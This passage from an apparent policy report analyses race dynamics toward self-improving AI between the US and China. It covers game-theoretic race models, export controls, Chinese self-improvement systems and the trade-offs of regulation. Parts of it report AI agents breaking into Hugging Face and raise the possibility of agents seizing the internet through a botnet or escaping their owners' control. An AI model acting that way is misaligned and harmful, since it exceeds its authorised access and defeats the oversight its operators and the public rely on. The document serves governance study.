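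The home country has the best chance to respond, because the parent company, its executives and much of its staff are still within its jurisdiction. It could hold the parent responsible for its research abroad and prohibit the export of models that can do AI research. It would have to act early, since a copied model can't be recalled. A state may even intervene after a company has moved away, as China did when it undid Meta's purchase of Manus, which had already moved from China to Singapore.

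Countries that supply advanced chips could respond next by refusing exports to a country that allows unattended self-improvement. American companies design most of these chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Export bans would work slowly, because the chips already in the data center would keep running, and better software would let the AI company do more with them.

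The EU's strength is its market. If the developer earned $50 billion a year, the AI Act's maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to get eight generations ahead might pay it. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, exclusion from that market would cost it $10 billion every year, a much stronger reason to comply. But unless the EU also required development records from sellers, the company could keep its best model abroad for research and sell Europeans a weaker one that complied with every rule.

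Britain could offer its testers' expertise and report publicly if the company refused them access. A country such as Kenya has an AI institute but neither a large market nor much control over chips, so it could do little except join a common position. Together, these countries could also offer the host access to advanced models and a share of the computing power if it adopted the waiting period, much as Altman suggested for his forum. A small host that wanted investment more than leadership in AI might well accept.

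Some of these responses would themselves cause disputes. Fu accuses unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain adversaries by cutting supply chains and applying their own laws beyond their borders. He would see a chip embargo in the name of safety as an example of this.

All of this assumes that the country with the weakest rule is fairly small. If it were the United States, the government best able to withhold chips would be the one that declined to act. China has its own developers, a huge home market and a policy of reducing its dependence on foreign technology, so outside pressure would work slowly, if at all. Each country would also suspect that a demand to adopt a waiting period was meant to let the other get ahead.

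## How rivalry between states could lead to self-improving AI

Rivalry between two governments can leave AI research without human direction, even if both want people to direct it. Suppose each suspects that the other's developers will hand their research to AI first. Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one, so neither government wants to be second, and each lets its developers give AI agents more of the work. The most obvious ways to save time would then be to cut back on safety tests and human approval.

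The pressure to cut tests and human review rises as AI automates more of the research. Suppose a new model takes 100 days, with 70 for research and 30 for these checks. Halving the checks would shorten the cycle by 15%. If AI reduces the research to 20 days, halving the checks would shorten the cycle by 30%, and if the research takes only five days, by 43%. If developers keep removing whatever slows them down most, they will eventually remove the person who approves the next step, so fully autonomous RSI could arrive without any official deciding in favor of it.

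The claim that rivalry leads to RSI can mean that nobody would build it otherwise, that rivalry brings it sooner, or that rivalry makes it less safe when it comes. Each claim needs different evidence. If companies in both countries would reach RSI by 2035 for profit, and rivalry between their governments moves the date to 2031, the world has four fewer years to prepare, but rivalry hasn't caused RSI. Most formal work on AI races is about general AI or superintelligence, so it applies to RSI only to the extent that developers would use automated research to build those systems.

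### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

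A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

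In one case, two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has a 45% chance of a safe win. A team that drops to 0.89 raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to about 51%, and its chance of a safe win to 45.4%. The other team then has the same reason to cut, and this continues until both reach 0.5, where the added risk from a further cut would cancel out the higher chance of finishing first. Each team then has a 25% chance of a safe win, half the chance it would have had if both had taken full precautions.

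With n teams in this state of ignorance, safety settles at μ/(en), or at 1 if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
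| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams and extra enmity add danger, and knowledge of rivals' capabilities can add to it too. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting further to overtake it. A leader with a big enough gap can therefore take full precautions, while one with a rival close behind takes large risks. This is a problem for proposals to publish shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, because two countries that found out they were nearly level might both speed up. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which is one way to reduce enmity.

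Both patterns have exceptions. At low enmity and low μ, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as the last row shows. More teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

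This model supports the claim that rivalry makes AI less safe. But because no team in the model can decline to build AI, it doesn't show whether rivalry would cause a state to build AI it otherwise wouldn't have built.

### A game in which states can pause

To address that question, a game has to include the option of pausing. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much the state choosing between the rows values each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

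| | Other state pauses | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Race** | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If both states pause, each gets 0.7 because they stay level and fairly safe but give up some of the benefits of faster progress. If both race, each gets 0.3 because neither gains a lasting lead and both face a high risk of losing control of their systems. A state that races alone gets 0.8 because it probably gets ahead, though its own system could escape control, a risk already included in the 0.8. The state left behind gets 0.1 because it is at its rival's mercy and would also suffer if the rival's system escaped control.

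Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other state races, racing gets it 0.3 rather than 0.1, and if the other doesn't, racing gets it 0.8 rather than 0.7. Both states therefore race and get 0.3, although both would prefer the 0.7 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here rivalry does cause the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the popular version of this argument, which is that we would like to stop, but if we don't build it, they will.

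Now suppose that AI is more dangerous, so racing alone is worth only 0.6. A state that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too. The two states could now settle on either both pausing or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should pause if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 0.4, a chance above 40% would be enough.

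Greater danger would also lower the payoff to a state that had paused, because a loss of control would harm that state too. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, allows for this in a game about recursive self-improvement (RSI) itself. Each side gains 1 from starting RSI and nothing from the other side's RSI, and each process does some expected damage to both sides. If that damage is 0.75 and the damage from two processes adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 1.5, starting RSI harms a state more than it benefits it, whatever its rival does, so neither should start.

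But two RSI processes may not do twice the damage of one. Perhaps every such process ends in disaster or none does, and nobody knows which, in which case a second process adds no danger. With expected damage of 1.5, a state would lose 0.5 by starting RSI alone, so it has no reason to go first. Once its rival has started, however, it loses 1.5 by staying out and only 0.5 by joining. So "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to join only if a second process adds little danger to the first. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. He also finds it odd that both sides would end up racing in this game, and suggests that the best explanation is habit, because everyone has pushed ahead with less ambitious AI for so long that they expect the same with RSI.

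In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) estimate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. In their model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that both race if they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. From 1.6 to about 8.9, each state does better to pause only if the other pauses too, so a pause depends on trust. Above that, each does better to pause even if the other races.

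When one state is ahead, it has more reason to pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind may see cutting corners as its only chance. The model can therefore produce an outcome in which only the leader pauses.

These thresholds depend on what governments believe about the danger, and a government that doesn't believe loss of control is possible will race at any threshold. The model also treats each state as a single rational player that chooses once, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can push leaders toward short-term choices. Their paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, also finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create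 conditions for cooperation.

### What a lead of six months is worth

How much a state gains by racing depends on how its lead changes after research is automated, which depends on r, the returns to research effort. Suppose two states have the same chips and follow the growth path described earlier, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes 7.6 months, but one state is six months behind the other. The table shows the leader's software efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

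| Time since the leader automated its research | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 years | 9.2 | 1.3 |

The follower stays six months behind the leader whether r is 1.2 or 0.7. At r = 1.2, progress speeds up, so the same six-month delay leaves a larger gap in capability every year. At r = 0.7, progress slows and the gap shrinks until the follower has nearly caught up, though it never overtakes the leader.

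A lead can be harmful even when r is below 1. If automation made research ten times faster from the first day, a six-month lead at r = 0.7 would leave the leader's software 32 times as efficient as the follower's on the day the follower automated. The ratio would fall to about 5 over the next six months, but a state could do a lot with its advantage in that time. At r = 1.2, the leader's software would reach its limits, whatever they are, just before the follower automated.

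These figures assume that the follower has to discover everything for itself. In practice it can copy the leader, which takes far fewer resources than research because the follower skips the ideas that failed. It can get methods, and sometimes the model itself, free from open publications, and it can use spies to get what companies don't publish. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that key information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. If the follower at r = 1.2 got every new method two months after the leader found it, and could use it immediately, then after four years it would be behind by a factor of 2.4 instead of 9.2.

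Theft is worth more when r is high because there is more to steal, but what the follower steals also goes out of date sooner. The follower would have to keep stealing, and it would need enough chips to use what it stole.

States have less reason to race when winning gives them a smaller lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, mutual pausing is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold drops to about 0.8 when the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7.

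Efficient software doesn't automatically give a state power over its rival. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. One country might have the best model while the other makes more robots and uses AI in more of its factories. A lead in cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or stop would be a serious advantage, but a lead of a few points on a benchmark might disappear with the next model release.

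### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that the same assumptions make a race self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The second is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival.

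If both are true, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centers and chip factories before the project is finished. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret, and a rival that hasn't noticed what is at stake isn't racing, so the leader has no need to race against it. The rival might hold back from attacking because it expects to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety. Theft wouldn't solve the problem, because if spies can steal the research, the leader loses its lead, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

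The danger of losing control also increases. Gaining an advantage over every other military and AI system probably requires very rapid progress, which could come from automated AI research in which each advance speeds up the next. That would leave the least time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's own army. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so the United States could lose its democracy despite winning the race.

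Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. Because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint, Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification could be enough to sustain that restraint.

A hypothetical example shows how much a state might have to trust its rival before holding back. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back only if it believed that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%, which is a lot of confidence to place in a rival when the evidence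 is imperfect.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a less hopeful conclusion. Countries are more likely to accelerate when they think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks of hurrying. If they think the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still accelerate. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is largely about which of these beliefs governments hold. The RAND model also assumes that one of the two countries will develop general AI, so, like "Racing to the precipice", it can't show that rivalry is the reason anyone does.

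The trap works only on a government that accepts all of its assumptions. A government could believe that AI will bring military dominance and that its own engineers will keep control. This is the most dangerous combination of beliefs, because the government still has a reason to race but loses its main reason for caution. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive attack less likely, but it would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control.

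Other parts of the argument are uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, though they think it might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, states have less to gain from racing and less reason to attack the leader.

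A more basic limit is that Katzke and Futerman have a deliberate state project in mind. They say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But a country that wants that advantage in AI will want its companies to do AI research faster, which they do by automating it. The country could approach RSI through many ordinary business decisions, without its leaders ever having to consider the trap.

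### Companies as the cause

Companies have their own reasons to automate research. Conitzer lists several new firms in the field, including Recursive, whose whole business is RSI. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff largely with others in their own country, so they would probably keep automating research even if every foreign AI program closed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the chance of disaster rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves general AI. In theory, therefore, a race can harm everyone in it even without hostile governments.

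A government can make companies in its own territory wait, but not companies abroad. Rivalry between states matters most here because it gives the government a reason not to use its power. Commercial competition may be enough to start automated research, while fear of the other country keeps the government from slowing it down. If so, rivalry between states does little to explain why anyone pursues recursive self-improvement, but it helps explain why self-improving AI might come sooner and with fewer checks.

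The two kinds of rivalry can also call for opposite remedies. Both Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer competitors can reduce the danger, so a government might merge its AI companies into one national project. The other country could see the merger as preparation for the race it fears. Suppose that such mergers reduce five teams to two but double the enmity between them from 0.5 to 1. In the model from "Racing to the precipice", with μ = 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 67% both before and after the mergers.

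## Whether the United States and China are racing toward it

The United States and China are competing over AI, but they could compete hard without either government trying to build self-improving systems. This would be a state race toward recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if a government named automated AI research as an aim, backed it with money, computing power or orders, and sped up when its rival made progress. Developers in the country would also have to be working on automated research. If a ministry told a developer to automate its research by 2028, then moved the date to 2027 after a rival's announcement, that would clearly be a state race toward RSI. A subsidy for AI in hospitals would not count, even if the minister talked about beating the other country.

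### What Washington is trying to win

In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan contains more than 90 measures on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Its opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, predict that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. By this standard, a country wins by having the most customers, suppliers and influence. A self-improving model that one company kept to itself would add little to these, at least at first.

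Trump came closer to a state research program in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order describes "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI agents in one platform, where the agents would test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge.

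The order names six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but not AI research, and it never mentions self-improvement. The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. A government that expected AI to start improving itself would probably set a more ambitious target. The platform's methods could carry over to AI research, because an agent that can plan and interpret chemistry experiments has some of the skills needed. But developers already have such agents, and much of the mission depends on money that Congress must approve.

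In late 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for general AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for the government to help secure frontier research, and claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Trump's order borrowed the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project but did not adopt its goal of building general AI.

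Trump made his best-known remark on the subject at a golf tournament in Ireland on September 13, 2026. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face stricter rules, and he replied that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The day before, Amodei had called for slower progress, partly because AI was increasingly helping to develop the next generation of models. Trump was therefore rejecting limits on a process that includes self-improvement, but he didn't call for speeding it up.

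### What Chinese developers have built

Chinese developers began to discuss self-improvement openly in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that major policymakers were in the audience. Several developers have since described systems that carry out part of the self-improvement process.

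| System | What the AI worked on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-Evolve, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | The design, data and training of small models | 105 model designs that beat a human one |
| M2.7, MiniMax | Its own training runs and the software around it | 30–50% of a team's daily work; scores up 30% on internal tests |
| GLM-5.1, Zhipu | The speed of a search program | About six times the previous best |
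| Hy4 preview, Tencent | Its own training methods, data and tests | An "early-stage" self-improvement loop |

The evidence for ASI-Evolve is the easiest to examine. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that consults notes on earlier work and adds lessons from each round. To design a more efficient attention mechanism, the system started with about 150 notes from 100 human-written papers and ran for 1,773 rounds. The team tested the promising designs in models with about 340 million parameters, and 105 beat DeltaNet, a human design. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, about one six-hundredth the size of Tencent's Hy4. The best produced the 0.97-point gain mentioned earlier, while the weakest scored below Mamba2, a stronger human design than DeltaNet.

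ASI-Evolve also found a better way to clean training data, which raised the average score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 40.2 to 44.1. Three of its reinforcement learning methods beat the standard method in every field the team tested. One raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 20% to 31.7%, a gain of three or four problems out of 30.

These are real research results, but people chose the tasks and the scores, and only 6.6% of the 105 successful architectures were novel. The rest drew on human papers or on the system's own earlier trials. ASI-Evolve accumulated better notes, but the language model doing the research stayed the same and was not replaced by the small models the system improved. In a separate geometry test, the system did about as well with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

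MiniMax's M2.7 came closer to RSI because it worked on its own training. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), researchers plan the experiments, then M2.7 monitors the runs, reads the logs, fixes code and adjusts settings. People still make the major decisions. In a separate experiment, M2.7 worked without human help for 100 rounds on a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It added a way to detect when an agent was stuck in a loop and found better settings. These changes raised performance by 30% on MiniMax's own tests, but M2.7 changed the scaffold rather than the model.

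Zhipu's claim is much narrower. The company let GLM-5.1 decide what to try next and when to submit a new version of a search program. Over more than 600 attempts, the model changed its approach six times and got the program to 21,500 queries per second, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*. The previous best, 3,547 by Claude Opus 4.6, came from a standard run of 50 rounds, so the comparison favors GLM-5.1. A faster search program doesn't make GLM-5.1 better at research, though the model's persistence would be useful for that work.

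*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside test, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. The experiments with ASI-Evolve and GLM-5.1 were bounded. M2.7 is harder to classify because it improved some of the machinery, but against tests that MiniMax had set.

Tencent makes the strongest claim. When it announced Hy4 preview in August, it said the model had proposed approaches to its own training, run experiments and used the results in later rounds. The company calls this an early-stage RSI loop, but a product announcement can't establish that Hy4's changes made it better at AI research. A day before the release, another Chinese company, ModelBest, published a press release through PR Newswire titled *China's AI Company is heading for RSI* (2026), so RSI had evidently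 become good advertising in China too.

### What Beijing wants from AI

In 2017, China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about using AI. It aims for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models that people design.

Tencent's products fit that emphasis. The Star's *Tencent unveils AI model in high-stakes test for OpenAI hire* (2026) reports that the company is developing an agent inside WeChat, its messaging and payments app, to hail taxis and book hotels. A company that earns money from such products has a reason to improve its models quickly, whether or not the government is interested in RSI.

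Chinese developers also give away much of their work. Xu and colleagues released ASI-Evolve's code, so an American laboratory can use it as easily as a Chinese one. A government that expected the first self-improving system to bring lasting dominance would have reason to keep such methods secret. Openness doesn't prove indifference to the race, though, because a country that is behind may gain more from outside users and contributors than it loses by helping the leader.

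Beijing responds to American policy. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the Chinese government sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. This suggests that China doesn't want to fall behind, but it is weaker evidence of a race than a decision to automate AI research first would be.

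### The gap in models and chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both estimates indirectly measure the gap between the United States and China, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. If software efficiency triples each year, four months of progress multiplies it by about 1.4 and seven months by 1.9.

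The gap in automated research could be larger than the gap between public releases, because it depends on the models that developers use internally. Suppose an American company uses a model for three months before releasing it, while a Chinese company releases its equivalent after one month. If the releases are four months apart, the American researchers had their model six months earlier. If a Chinese developer kept its best model private, the estimates could instead overstate the gap.

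An advantage in chips may last longer than a few months' lead in models. Tencent planned to double its spending on AI to more than $5 billion in 2026, a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies spend on data centers in a year. American export controls have also limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022.

How much these limits matter depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose American developers have 100,000 chips for research, Chinese developers have 20,000, and a nearly full-size test takes 10,000 chips for a month. The Americans can run ten such tests a month and the Chinese two. If better AI researchers can learn the same things from fewer or smaller tests, China can make up for part of its shortage. If large tests are the bottleneck, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, better AI researchers would help little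 and the chip shortage would still hold China back.

Five times as many experiments wouldn't necessarily bring five times the progress. In the growth model described earlier, if λ is 0.5, fivefold effort multiplies the growth rate by only 2.2 at the same level of efficiency. China could also learn the results of American experiments from publications or spies, even if it lacked the chips to repeat them. Export controls are therefore most useful when experiments are hard to replace and their results are hard to copy.

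The controls are the best evidence that the US government is racing toward something like RSI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, influential members of the Biden administration came to believe that general AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. This reasoning is close to the case for racing to RSI, although the controls worked by slowing China down. But the belief spread largely after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a month after the first broad controls, so it explains the later policy better than the original decision.

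Trump's policy fits this logic less well. In December 2025, he announced that his administration would approve licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". A government determined to reach RSI first would be reluctant to sell its rival the chips needed for the experiments.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision to sell the chips on the grounds that AI progress has plateaued and that strict controls could cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The argument depends on superintelligence not being imminent, and that assumption looks weaker now that METR's later study has found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The finding doesn't show that superintelligence is imminent,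 but it fits poorly with a plateau and increases the possible harm from selling the chips.

### Who promoted the race

American technology companies have also benefited from describing AI as a race with China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance at Cambridge, and several co-authors have traced how the industry used the idea of a race to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Scale AI had already won a $249 million defense contract when its head at the time, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's second inauguration saying that America "must win the AI war".

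Wang's position was more complicated than the advertisement suggests. Two months later, according to Common Dreams, he published a paper with Dan Hendrycks and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The paper warned that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centers. Schmidt had chaired a national commission that warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Wang and Schmidt could consistently want America to stay ahead in AI while fearing an open race for superintelligence, a distinction politicians lose when they talk about "winning AI".

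A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and Transformer acknowledges that some supporters of the story have sincere concerns. Transformer also has ties of its own, since its main funder supported two of the research institutes that helped shape Biden's policy. The stronger objection to the story is that a Chinese plan to lead the world in AI, or to put agents into most devices, doesn't show that China is trying to build superintelligence first.

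But a race can become real because both sides believe in it. In the earlier game, a state should pause if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will pause too. If industry lobbying lowers its estimate from 70% to 60%, the state races. The rival sees this and has less reason to pause, even if it never intended to race.

In September 2026, Amodei argued that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, to give them room to slow down safely. China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticizing "narratives of threat". Beijing took his argument for slower development as an argument for keeping China behind. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing safety rules into law would make the United States "lose the race to China".

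So far, both governments have mostly expressed this fear about AI in general. It could lead to a race toward RSI if officials came to believe that automated research determines who has the best chips, weapons and commercial models. They would then have to pursue such research to achieve their existing aim of leadership.

### A company race that governments allow

The evidence for a race between companies is much stronger than the evidence for one between states. OpenAI has a target date for an automated researcher, and Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude leads. According to Chow, leading American companies have made recursive self-improvement a priority as they try to widen their lead over Chinese ones. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* points out that MiniMax announced the model in March 2026, soon after OpenAI made similar claims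 about GPT-5.3-Codex. But the companies also compete with others in their own country, so the short gap between these announcements doesn't show that rivalry between the states caused them.

There is strong evidence that the United States and China are competing over AI in general. Each government wants to lead, supports its own industry and resists slowing down for fear of the other. The evidence that either is deliberately racing toward recursive self-improvement is weak. Neither has made it a public aim, and their known state programs are mainly about science, infrastructure and applications. Washington has gone further than Beijing in describing AI as a race to win, and American companies have gone further in automating research, but Washington hasn't set up a state program for self-improving AI.

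A secret program could make this assessment wrong. Even without one, the distinction between private and state research could become less clear, since both governments already treat frontier AI as a security asset. The research would become a state project if a government reserved large amounts of compute for automated AI research, took direct control of a frontier developer or set a deadline for a model to design its successor. If Chinese laboratories that had published freely suddenly stopped publishing on self-improvement, that would be a reason for suspicion, though commercial secrecy could also explain it.

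## How a race affects regulation and security

Even without a state program for self-improving AI, the fear of falling behind China already affects what American politicians will accept in a safety law. It could also push governments toward sabotage or secret research.

### The China argument against regulation

American opponents of limits on AI often warn about losing the race to China. House Speaker Johnson called such a loss "a threat to every single American", according to CBS News. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) extends the argument to AI companies' own calls for restraint.

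The argument assumes that a safety rule slows American developers, and that Chinese developers, who don't have to follow it, then catch up. Some duties slow developers more than others, and the table gives a rough ranking.

| Duty | Likely delay to each new model |
|---|---|
| Reports on incidents and automation | Almost none |
| Evaluators inside the company | Small |
| Protection of models and code | Small once in place, possibly weeks to set up |
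| Test with a deadline | No longer than the deadline |
| Waiting period | Up to 60 or 90 days |
| An agency's approval before training | As long as the agency takes |
| Pause | The whole length of the pause |

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese companies keep their present pace. A requirement that delayed each new model by two days would use up the lead after about 135 models. A 90-day wait for each model, with all other work stopped, would use it up after three. The argument that regulation would let China catch up is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral pause or an open-ended approval process, but a weak objection to reporting requirements. It is also a weak objection to a rule that someone at the company must approve each successor, if that person needs days rather than months.

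Legislators can also limit the delay from testing. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, the government's testing center must evaluate a model before release, but the developer may release it if the center hasn't finished by a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's marked-up copy of the blueprint, points out that this requirement is effective only if the center has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

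Security can slow a company down. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, and strict compartments make research agents less useful. But security also protects a company's lead, since a rival that steals a model can skip the work of building it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, likewise treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive AI strategy.

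The other assumption, that China would overtake a slower United States, is also uncertain. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi estimates a larger American lead than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier far by itself.

Some safety rules would also be worth having whatever China does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment uses the term "AI safety in parallel" for an approach in which each country keeps advancing the technology but reduces the risks at home because its own security requires it. For example, a government can check whether its companies are losing control of their research agents without waiting for a foreign government to do the same.

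### Slowing down by the size of the lead

A country that is ahead could also use its lead to slow down. The best-known case for this is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei had come to think that investing in safety was no longer enough unless progress also slowed. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

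Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the failures researchers now need to study. He believes that with today's models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Frontier companies would let in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

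The second step depends on the lead over China. According to Bauschard, who quotes and summarizes the passage, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. He warns that if those projects got ahead, China could use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months, and American companies slow to two thirds of their present pace while Chinese companies keep theirs. The Chinese companies would catch up after 27 months, by which time the slowdown would have delayed American progress by nine months. Slowing by a different amount would change when they catch up, but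 the delay at that point would still equal the lead. Even with a 12-month lead, American companies slowing down alone would therefore gain at most one year before Chinese companies caught up, which is the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants.

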